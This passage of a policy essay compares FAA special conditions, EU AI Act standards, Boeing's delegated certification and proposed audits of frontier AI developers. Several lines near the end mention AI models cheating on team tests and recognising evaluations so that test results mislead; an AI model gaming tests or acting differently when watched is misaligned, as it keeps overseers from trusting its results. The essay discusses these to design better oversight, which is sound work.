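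This is encouraging for supporters of waiting, because the standards arrived after only one postponement. But the drafters had a more settled subject than AI. An engineer can check in a few minutes whether a router demands a password, and security specialists largely agree that it should. It is harder to check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

The EU let its new medical device law apply in May 2021 with few harmonised standards in place. The Commission published its first list that July and has kept adding to it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) updated the list for neurosurgical implants, sterilisation and several other subjects, more than four and a half years after the law began to apply. Meanwhile, manufacturers could rely on standards that represented the state of the art, even if the Commission had not cited them. The EU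 did give many older devices extra years to comply, partly because there were too few notified bodies to assess them.

Smith adds that revising one cement standard has taken more than a decade, and that AI is presumably harder. Standards for newer digital laws may also be slow to arrive. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected products, came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027.

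Long drafting times also affect who can take part. In a 2025 evaluation of its standards policy, the Commission found that the length of the process and the cost of participating were among the main difficulties for groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. A small charity may have to drop out after the first year of meetings, while a company can treat several years of them as a business expense.

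### How special conditions end

A special condition does not expire; it remains part of the certification basis for its aircraft even after the feature it covers has become ordinary. The need to write new conditions for later aircraft can end, though, and the FAA's conditions on radio interference show how long that can take.

By the late 1980s, aircraft relied on electronics for critical functions such as flight control. Radio and radar transmitters on the ground were becoming more powerful, and composite materials shielded the electronics less than aluminium had. The FAA's regulations did not adequately cover the danger of interference, so the agency wrote special conditions for one aircraft after another.

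Writing a general rule required better information about the strength of the fields that aircraft encounter near airports, ships and military radar. American and European specialists worked on common requirements during the 1990s. The FAA proposed a rule in February 2006 and adopted it in August 2007. The rule sets test levels according to the consequences of failure, so a system essential for continued safe flight has to withstand much stronger fields than one whose failure would make the crew's job harder.

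Until December 2012, the FAA also let manufacturers install a critical system without testing it to the new level if it had already met a special condition on radio interference and its resistance to radio fields had not changed. The special conditions had given the agency two decades of evidence about real equipment, which it trusted enough to rely on in the rule.

But two decades is a long time to keep writing nearly the same text. Security for aircraft computer networks followed a similar course. In January 2008 the FAA issued special conditions to stop passengers on the Boeing 787 from reaching the aircraft's control systems through its onboard networks. It wrote similar conditions for later aircraft and did not propose a general rule until August 2024, more than 16 years after the first conditions.

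Sometimes the FAA repeatedly issues special conditions on the same subject. In 2019 it issued one for large panes of glass in the passenger cabin of a Dassault business jet. The regulations had not anticipated so much glass near passengers, who could be hurt if a pane shattered or came loose in a hard landing. In 2024 the FAA issued a similar condition for Gulfstream. Glass partitions were no longer new by then, but the regulations still didn't cover them.

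This repetition is reasonable for a feature that appears mainly in a few luxury aircraft. A general rule takes years of drafting and consultation, and the FAA has more urgent things to do. Each time, copying the old text is quicker than replacing it, partly because the FAA can skip a repeat consultation. Over 20 years, though, a general rule might have taken less work.

In 2016, the FAA replaced many of its detailed rules for small aeroplanes with broad goals. These covered features that the old rules had missed, which reduced the need for special conditions. The existing special conditions remained useful as accepted means of compliance. For example, if the FAA had once written a special condition for a lithium battery in a small aeroplane, a later manufacturer could propose the same text as its way of meeting the broad requirement on electrical safety, and the FAA would not have to decide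 whether lithium batteries were still "novel or unusual".

This ends an interim quickly because nobody has to wait for a standards body. But the later manufacturer does not have to follow the old text, and FAA engineers have to judge any alternative the manufacturer prefers.

### Electric air taxis

Electric air taxis take off vertically like helicopters and then fly on wings like aeroplanes. The FAA first planned to treat them as small aeroplanes and add special conditions where necessary, but this became awkward because the aircraft were new in so many ways. In 2022 it put them in a special class instead, for which it assembles a complete set of requirements from the rules for aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, and adds new text to fill the gaps.

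Joby Aviation, a Californian company, applied for approval of its air taxi in November 2018. The FAA published proposed requirements for it four years later. In 2023 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that gaps in the regulations and a lack of consensus within the FAA were slowing the work. Joby's final requirements came out in March 2024, and those for Archer Aviation, a competitor, followed in May. The companies did not know for certain what they had to prove until then, and they still had to prove it before the FAA could approve their aircraft.

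The FAA soon drew on this experience to issue more general guidance, which other makers of small electric air taxis could use from 2025 to propose their own requirements. Several companies were developing similar aircraft, and the agency could see that it would otherwise repeat the same work for each. EASA, Europe's regulator, had taken a similar approach in July 2019, when it published one special condition for the whole class of small vertical take-off aircraft instead of writing one for each design.

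Standards and special conditions can also develop together. When the company magniX applied to certify electric aircraft engines, the FAA based its special conditions partly on a standard that ASTM International had already published for such engines, so it didn't have to invent all the requirements itself. The FAA made these conditions binding in 2021, long before any general regulation on electric engines.

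A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would speed up the certification of air taxis. Congress can help by giving the FAA more staff or setting a deadline for it to answer applicants. A deadline can keep applications from waiting unreviewed, but the FAA still needs test results to judge them. If engineers don't know how a battery-powered aircraft behaves after losing two of its motors, the agency can meet the deadline only by refusing approval or accepting weaker evidence.

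### Comparing the durations

The starting points in this table differ because an interim has no single beginning. The aviation intervals start at the first special condition or the manufacturer's application, and the EU standards intervals start at the Commission's request.

| Subject | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio interference with aircraft | Special conditions by the late 1980s | General rule, August 2007 | About 20 years |
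| Security of aircraft networks | Boeing 787 conditions, January 2008 | Proposed general rule, August 2024 | More than 16 years to reach a proposal |
| Aircraft lithium batteries | Boeing 787 conditions, September 2007 | Revised industry standard, December 2017 | About 10 years |
| Large glass panes in aircraft cabins | Dassault condition, 2019 | Still under special conditions in 2024 | At least 5 years |
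| Joby's air taxi | Application, November 2018 | Final requirements for that model, March 2024 | 5 years 4 months |
| Cybersecurity of radio equipment in the EU | Request, August 2022 | Standards cited, January 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| AI quality management in the EU | Request, May 2023 | Standard cited, October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| AI accuracy in the EU | Request, May 2023 | Unfinished in December 2026 | More than 3 years 6 months |

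Leading AI developers, by contrast, were releasing new frontier models every few months in 2026. A developer that releases one every three months would release about 13 in the time EN 18286 took to go from request to legal effect, and about 80 in the time the FAA needed for its rule on radio interference.

A process standard such as EN 18286 can remain useful through many model releases, though the standards that last longest often reveal the least about a particular capability. A test of whether a model can break into a company's network is likely to become outdated sooner, because the next model may be able to do something the test doesn't cover.

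The figures also exaggerate how badly aviation compares with the EU. Throughout the 20 years of special conditions on radio interference, the FAA could hold each new aircraft design with vulnerable electronics to a binding requirement. This was tedious for the agency's engineers, but passengers were protected. In the EU, the postponed duties do not yet bind companies that sell hiring software, so applicants have less protection during a much shorter interim. An extra year matters more when people are still waiting for protection than when they already have it and only the rules need tidying.

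### Whether temporary rules bring a standard closer

Interim rules can provide the experience needed to write a good standard. After applying ten special conditions, a regulator knows which requirements manufacturers misunderstood, which tests gave unreliable results and which features did not matter. Without that experience, a committee writing a test for a new capability has to guess which problems will arise. The FAA drew on this kind of experience for both its rule on radio interference and its guidance on air taxis.

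AI regulators could gain experience much faster than the FAA did, because developers release models so often. A regulator that wrote a condition for every frontier model able to work in large teams might have a dozen sets of results within a year or two. It could compare how much each model cheated, see whether the planted violations still worked, and revise the test for the next model. Standards bodies could then start from a test that developers had used.

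On the other hand, a temporary rule that works tolerably well removes the pressure to replace it. The long run of special conditions on radio interference and aircraft networks is consistent with this. Manufacturers could get their aircraft approved, the FAA could copy its earlier text, and another year's delay to the general rule caused no crisis. But the delay had other causes, including the need to measure radio fields and to agree on requirements with European authorities. The record doesn't show how much sooner the rule would have arrived without special conditions, but it suggests that in the meantime the FAA would have had to refuse approval or allow aircraft with inadequate protection.

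Critics of the EU's postponement make a similar argument about deadlines, and the timing again only partly supports it. The standards bodies reported serious delays in September 2024, more than a year before the Commission proposed moving the dates, so the postponement can't have caused the original delays. The work on accuracy did fall further behind after the proposal, but EN 18286 was finished during the same months. The committee was also short of experts and trying to satisfy the Commission's criticisms, and either could explain the further delay on accuracy.

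The stronger criticism is that a postponement produces very little experience. Because the high-risk duties do not apply, no authority has had to decide whether 91 percent agreement with recruiters is accurate enough, and no company has had to defend its choice. The drafters will learn something from research and companies' voluntary tests, but they will have no decisions or disputes to study and no evidence about which tests companies can manipulate. A few national authorities could start building this experience before December 2027 by inviting companies to submit their accuracy tests for a trial assessment and publishing the results without the companies' names.

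An AI regulator that writes special conditions could also commit to starting work on a general rule, or publishing its reasons for not doing so, once it has imposed nearly the same condition on a set number of models, such as three. This would be safer than giving each condition an expiry date. If a condition lapsed before its replacement was ready, a developer would have no requirement to meet, and companies that expected this might have a reason to delay the replacement.

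## Who checks compliance once standards exist

A test that was new and contentious when a regulator first demanded it can become routine. After two decades of special conditions on radio interference, for example, an experienced engineer at an aircraft company could probably judge the test results as well as one at the FAA.

Once standards exist, regulators often let companies do more of the checking, which frees the regulators' own experts for unfamiliar problems. The person who decides whether a product complies may then depend on its maker for a salary.

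### How the FAA delegates findings

American aviation authorities have relied on private individuals to help examine and test aircraft since the 1920s, according to Elias. The current system is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 to replace several older schemes. It lets a qualified company set up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency.

Suppose a manufacturer changes the reading lights above passengers' seats. One of its design engineers tests the new lights and prepares evidence that they meet the regulations. A member of the ODA unit, who works for the same manufacturer, reviews the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the lights comply. The FAA itself may never look at them. In that role, the unit member is legally distinct from the manufacturer and must act independently of it, but the manufacturer still sets their pay.

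The FAA still writes the requirements, including special conditions, and decides which tasks each company may take on. Under *Issuance of certificates*, the section of the U.S. Code that permits delegation, the agency can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. It can also reconsider a delegate's decision, and must change or reverse any it finds unreasonable.

The FAA can use these powers well only if it knows what its delegates are doing, and it has few people to check. According to Elias's 2021 report, the FAA office mainly responsible for certifying Boeing's designs had a staff of about 40. American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing’s Safety Oversight* puts the number of Boeing delegates at 1,400, or 35 for each member of that office, although other FAA offices also oversee the company.

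Delegates can end up doing most of the certification work. The Transportation Department Inspector General's 2015 audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, found that one manufacturer had approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. A high percentage isn't alarming in itself, because most of an airliner is conventional, but the 13 percent the FAA kept left out MCAS, the part of the 737 MAX that most needed outside review.

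### What section 106 requires

Congress tried to protect the most important checks with section 106 of the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law does not completely ban the FAA from delegating certification of novel or unusual design features for critical components, though some summaries say it does, including the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.

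Section 106 applies to any "critical system design feature" of a large transport aeroplane, meaning one whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance for such a feature, or the review of a required safety assessment, until it has "reviewed and validated any underlying assumptions related to human factors". These include assumptions about how quickly pilots will notice a fault and whether they will understand a warning. After validating them, the FAA may delegate the finding even if the feature is entirely new. It can skip this step if it determines that the task is routine.

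The law mentions novel features only as one example of features that can be critical. A feature counts as critical if its failure could be hazardous, for example by causing a crash, whether it is an ordinary rudder control or an unusual coffee machine.

*Division V*, another summary, from Senator Cantwell's office, correctly explains that the FAA must check the human-factors assumptions first, but it omits the exception for routine tasks. Under that exception, a busy FAA manager might have agreed with Boeing that MCAS was nothing new and treated its review as routine. The Act's disclosure rules make such a mistake less likely.

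Congress wrote section 106 with the 737 MAX in mind, and the FAA would now have to validate Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times before delegating. But section 106 would not have required the agency to check the mistaken assumption behind the 787's battery tests, which was about heat and chemistry. A rule that covered every assumption on which a catastrophe might depend would be safer but would take much more of the FAA's time.

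### EASA's level of involvement

In Europe, EASA decides how closely to check each part of a project. It considers the evidence in groups, such as all the tests of a landing gear's strength. For each group, it estimates how likely the manufacturer is to have missed a requirement without noticing, and how much harm this could do. EU certification rules require it to consider at least how novel the feature is, how complex the design or its tests are, how critical the design is to safety, and how the manufacturer has performed in that field.

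EASA's guidance sorts the results into four risk classes. In the lowest, the agency accepts the manufacturer's evidence without verifying it. In the highest, its experts review a large amount of data, study the test results in detail and take part in many of the tests.

EASA would probably check little of a company's work on a landing gear if the company had already certified ten similar ones without trouble. If the same company used a neural network to help land the aircraft, EASA would have reason to check more closely, because the feature would be new, complex and critical. The company's record on landing gear would count for little, because neural networks are a different field.

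EASA's system handles new features better than section 106 does, because novelty matters whatever kind of assumption is involved. EASA must also adjust its involvement when new information appreciably changes the risk. A change like Boeing's fourfold increase in how far MCAS could move the tail would be a good reason to do so. However, the manufacturer proposes the risk assessment in its application, so EASA also depends on the company to describe accurately what is new.

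### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment of a high-risk system. For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance or infer emotions, the choice of assessor depends on standards.

Suppose a company sells software that identifies banned fans on stadium cameras. If it applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering the Act's technical requirements, it may assess the software itself or have a notified body assess it. A notified body must assess the software if no standards or common specifications exist, or if the company has applied only part of the relevant standard. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part.

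A notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests, run its own and, where necessary, obtain the training data. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, after which the company needs a new assessment. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

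The stadium company could not assess itself under the standards available in December 2026, because EN 18286 does not cover requirements such as accuracy, data and human oversight. When standards are late, biometric systems therefore get more outside scrutiny, provided there are enough notified bodies to do it.

Providers of most other high-risk systems assess themselves, whether or not standards exist. These are the systems that Annex III lists outside biometrics, including software for hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The company whose software ranks job applicants must check its own quality management, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it developed the software as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can put the software on the market. No outsider has to examine its 91 percent figure beforehand, although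 a national authority can investigate later.

The hiring company would still check its own compliance under a new standard, but the standard would make its assessment more precise and harder for an authority to challenge.

The Act's preamble gives outside certifiers' limited experience with these systems as one reason for self-assessment. This is a fair reason to start gradually, but companies then judge themselves when tests are least settled and an independent opinion would be most useful. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems later, after considering whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

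AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which may already require assessment by a notified body. Where that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying standards, the manufacturer can do so only by also applying standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

The July 2026 amendment mainly changed when these procedures begin. The Commission also tried, in its proposal, to clarify that a system covered by both a product law and Annex III should follow the product law's procedure.

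The postponement could indirectly reduce outside checking. On the original date, every provider of a new biometric system would have needed a notified body to assess the system, because no harmonised standard was in force. If all the necessary standards are ready by December 2027, many providers will be able to assess themselves from the first day.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's stricter class

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also rewards manufacturers for following standards. Manufacturers can assess ordinary products themselves, but the Act sets stricter rules for two classes of "important" products. The first class includes password managers, routers and smart locks, which manufacturers can assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. The second class includes firewalls, which need an outside assessment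 even if the manufacturer follows every relevant standard.

| Product | If the company does not follow a suitable standard | If it follows standards covering the relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system under the AI Act | Notified body | The company may assess itself |
| Hiring software under the AI Act | The company assesses itself | The company assesses itself |
| Password manager under the Cyber Resilience Act | Outside assessment | The company may assess itself |
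| Firewall under the Cyber Resilience Act | Outside assessment | Outside assessment |

Free and open-source products in either class are an exception. Their manufacturers can assess the products themselves if they publish the technical documentation, so that anyone can look for mistakes.

The rule for firewalls is the best of these models for a new AI capability. Under the AI Act's biometric rule, a company could start assessing itself as soon as the Commission cites the last necessary standard, before anyone knows how well the new tests work. Keeping a notified body involved for the first few years would give regulators a chance to find out. The Commission could let companies assess themselves once they and outside assessors were regularly reaching the same results.

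### What auditors found about delegation

The 2015 audit of the FAA's system examined six companies with ODA units. These companies had 411 delegates working at suppliers, which often build major parts of an aircraft. In fiscal year 2014, the FAA reviewed the work of 16 of these delegates (4 percent) and none of the 101 who worked abroad.

One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 delegates and reviewed nine of them. The auditors' statistician calculated that a suitable sample would have been almost 60. If ten of 400 delegates were doing poor work, a random sample of nine would miss all ten about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for a sample of 60.

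The FAA also spent much of its effort on trivial problems. About half of the 123 findings from its team audits of five companies were minor, such as a document that used a company's marketing name instead of its official one. In one case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to resolve a problem with informal notes left in a project folder. Of the FAA engineers and inspectors on the six teams, 44 percent had not completed the minimum number of inspections.

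In its reply, the FAA argued that aircraft production and repairs would be "unacceptably delayed" without delegation, and promised to concentrate its oversight on the greatest risks. Six years later, in an audit prompted by the 737 MAX crashes, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had still not done so. FAA engineers were struggling to do certification work while also overseeing Boeing's delegates, and Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure that the delegates were independent enough.

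These audits measured the quality of the FAA's supervision, so they don't show how often delegates approved something they should have rejected. Most of the unreviewed delegates may have done excellent work, but the FAA had no good way of knowing.

### Pressure on Boeing's delegates

According to Elias, almost 40 percent of respondents to a 2016 survey of Boeing's own delegates said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2018 and 2019, seven internal audits by Boeing's ODA found no violations of the FAA's rules on such pressure, although one noted that some people lacked confidence in the process for reporting it. The FAA later interviewed or surveyed 32 of the 1,400 delegates, and 35 percent, or about 11 people, described an environment that did not support independence. The sample was too small to establish how common the problem was, but the responses were a good reason to investigate further.

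The FAA's web page *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) describes an expert review, ordered by Congress, of Boeing's safety culture and its ODA. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It made 53 recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and the FAA accepted all of them.

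The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* credits Boeing with reducing opportunities for interference by separating the management of delegates from its design engineers and business units. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn. Some delegates had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing also gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working.

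Some of the interference came from within the FAA. Agency staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegate and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. Moving a decision from a Boeing employee to an FAA employee would not prevent this. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question.

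Delegates who reported pressure could also wait a long time for an answer. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations that Boeing had passed to the FAA. The agency had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Delays this long give employees a strong reason not to file a complaint against a manager.

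### Powers withdrawn and restored

After the crashes, the FAA took back Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. It did this for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, but left the rest of Boeing's ODA in place.

The final inspection was a sensible place for the FAA to step in because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate, and FAA managers thought delegates were most likely to face pressure then. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft to a delegate at any time, but the FAA required the company to schedule inspections in advance, which removed some of the pressure to rush.

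In August 2023, FAA officials asked to return the power to Boeing because they had seen steady improvement in its aircraft. The 2024 audit found that, in the same officials' data, the average number of problems in each 737 inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the 31 months before the request. For the 787, the officials had data from only three inspections. They also didn't know about the open allegations of undue pressure. The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the power, but could not produce them.

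In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. A photograph taken at Boeing's factory showed the panel in place with retaining bolts missing from three visible positions.

An inspector's independence may matter less than whether the inspector is there at the right stage. Only FAA employees could issue the aircraft's certificate when Boeing delivered it in October 2023, so critics of delegation can't blame the missing bolts on a Boeing delegate's final signature. By the final inspection, it is too late to watch a crew put a panel back, and the auditors found that FAA inspectors seldom visited outside the first shift on weekdays.

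The FAA eventually found a better way to decide whether Boeing could certify its own aircraft, by comparing Boeing's findings with those of FAA inspectors. In September 2025 it had Boeing and FAA inspectors take turns issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly (FAA, 2025). It restored Boeing's power to certify all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, after the two groups' findings about production quality had been comparable for eight months (FAA, 2026). This freed FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

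This trial compared Boeing and FAA inspections of similar aircraft in the same period, which is much stronger evidence than an official's impression of improvement. But everyone knew which group was inspecting each week, and the FAA's announcement gives no figures. Two groups can also agree because they miss the same faults. And the trial covered a fairly routine task, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing's delegates should judge a new flight-control system.

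### The case for delegation

A special committee of aviation and safety experts, appointed by the Transportation Secretary after the 737 MAX crashes, defended the system in January 2020. In its summary, the committee described a "strong, unwavering commitment to the primacy of safety" among the people it met (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020). Elias reports that the committee found delegation appropriate and effective, and thought that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The committee still recommended making ODA units completely independent when they act for the FAA.

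Members of Congress disagreed about the report. Representative Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, thought it refuted the idea that the whole system needed rebuilding, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chairman, answered that "346 people died because the system failed". The 2020 Act was closer to a compromise. It kept delegation but gave the FAA responsibility for approving and removing individual delegates, and created penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

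The best argument for delegation is that company engineers know their products in detail and the FAA could not easily replace them. Hiring an FAA employee for each of Boeing's 1,400 delegates would roughly double the staff of the agency's certification service. Many delegates also do other work, so the FAA would need fewer than 1,400 new employees, but they would still have to learn Boeing's designs from outside the company.

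Supporters of delegation can also point to the low rate of fatal accidents during the decades it has been used, which makes it hard to argue that company employees usually approve unsafe aircraft. But the low rate doesn't show that delegation caused the good record, and delegates spent most of those decades checking designs and tests that the industry understood well. The record is therefore reassuring about delegating routine findings, but the 737 MAX is a serious warning against using it to justify delegating new kinds of findings.

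### Independent audits of AI developers

Illinois has chosen outside auditors instead of company delegates to check frontier AI developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

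An outside auditor does not depend on the developer for promotion, which avoids one of the problems at Boeing, but may depend on it for fees. There are only about five leading companies, so a specialist firm that loses one client could lose a fifth of its market. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies, limiting how long each assignment lasts, and receiving the full report at the same time as the developer.

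The auditor also needs criteria to audit against. Without a technical standard, the easiest thing to check is whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The FAA's experience with trivial findings suggests that auditors may also concentrate on whether documents are complete, because that is easier to establish than whether a test would reveal a dangerous capability.

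Annual audits are also slow for companies that release a new model every few months. The auditor might spend weeks examining a model that most customers had stopped using. The yearly audit could instead cover the company's security, record-keeping and testing methods, with a shorter review whenever a model has an important new capability.

Qualified auditors will be as hard to find as qualified regulators, since both need to understand model training, computer security and evaluation design. Even aviation has trouble keeping specialists. The expert panel on Boeing heard that experienced delegates were leaving without being replaced, and that the FAA office overseeing them had a similar problem.

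Rules against conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. The 2020 aviation law bars new FAA employees from overseeing a former employer in the industry for one year. A similar rule for AI auditors would be reasonable, but an expert who had recently worked for two of the five leading developers could then audit only the other three. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on fees, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts.

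Regulators can make better use of scarce experts by dividing the work. An ordinary auditor can check whether a developer kept its records and reported incidents on time. Specialists can then focus on new tests and the assumptions behind them.

### What should bring the regulator back

A developer's past success with a test is useful evidence only while the test still fits the model. The regulator should therefore be able to take back one check from a developer without taking over the rest, as the FAA did with Boeing's airworthiness certificates. The triggers below for doing so are suggestions.

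| Event | Check the regulator should take back |
|---|---|
| A model gains a new capability, such as working in large teams | Whether the existing tests cover it, and the first tests designed for it |
| An incident shows behaviour that testing missed | The failed test and any others that rely on the same assumption |
| A model becomes better at recognising evaluations | Every test whose result depends on the model behaving normally |
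| Delegates or auditors report pressure to approve a model | The disputed finding, until the regulator has investigated |

The EU has a partial version of the first trigger in Article 43, which requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. But a company that was allowed to assess its own original system may be able to assess the modified one too. If the stadium software learned to recognise people by how they walk, someone outside the company should decide whether a standard written for faces was still adequate.

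A regulator could also adapt section 106 to AI. Before a developer or its auditor made a finding about a dangerous capability, the regulator would validate the assumptions behind the test, which might include that a person will notice an agent's mistake in time to stop it. Unlike section 106, the rule should also cover technical assumptions, such as that a model can't tell a test from ordinary work. The regulator would have to define routine tasks narrowly, perhaps by limiting them to tests it had already supervised on several similar models.

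The regulator should use criteria published in advance to decide whether to return a check to the developer. The alternating weeks at Boeing suggest how to collect the evidence, but a regulator can improve on them by not revealing which evaluations it will repeat. Suppose a developer runs 200 evaluations and the regulator secretly repeats 40, chosen at random. If 20 of the developer's results are wrong, the regulator has about a 99 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If only two are wrong, it has about a 64 percent chance of missing both. Random checks are therefore a good way to find a careless developer, but the regulator should repeat all of the few tests on which a catastrophe might depend.
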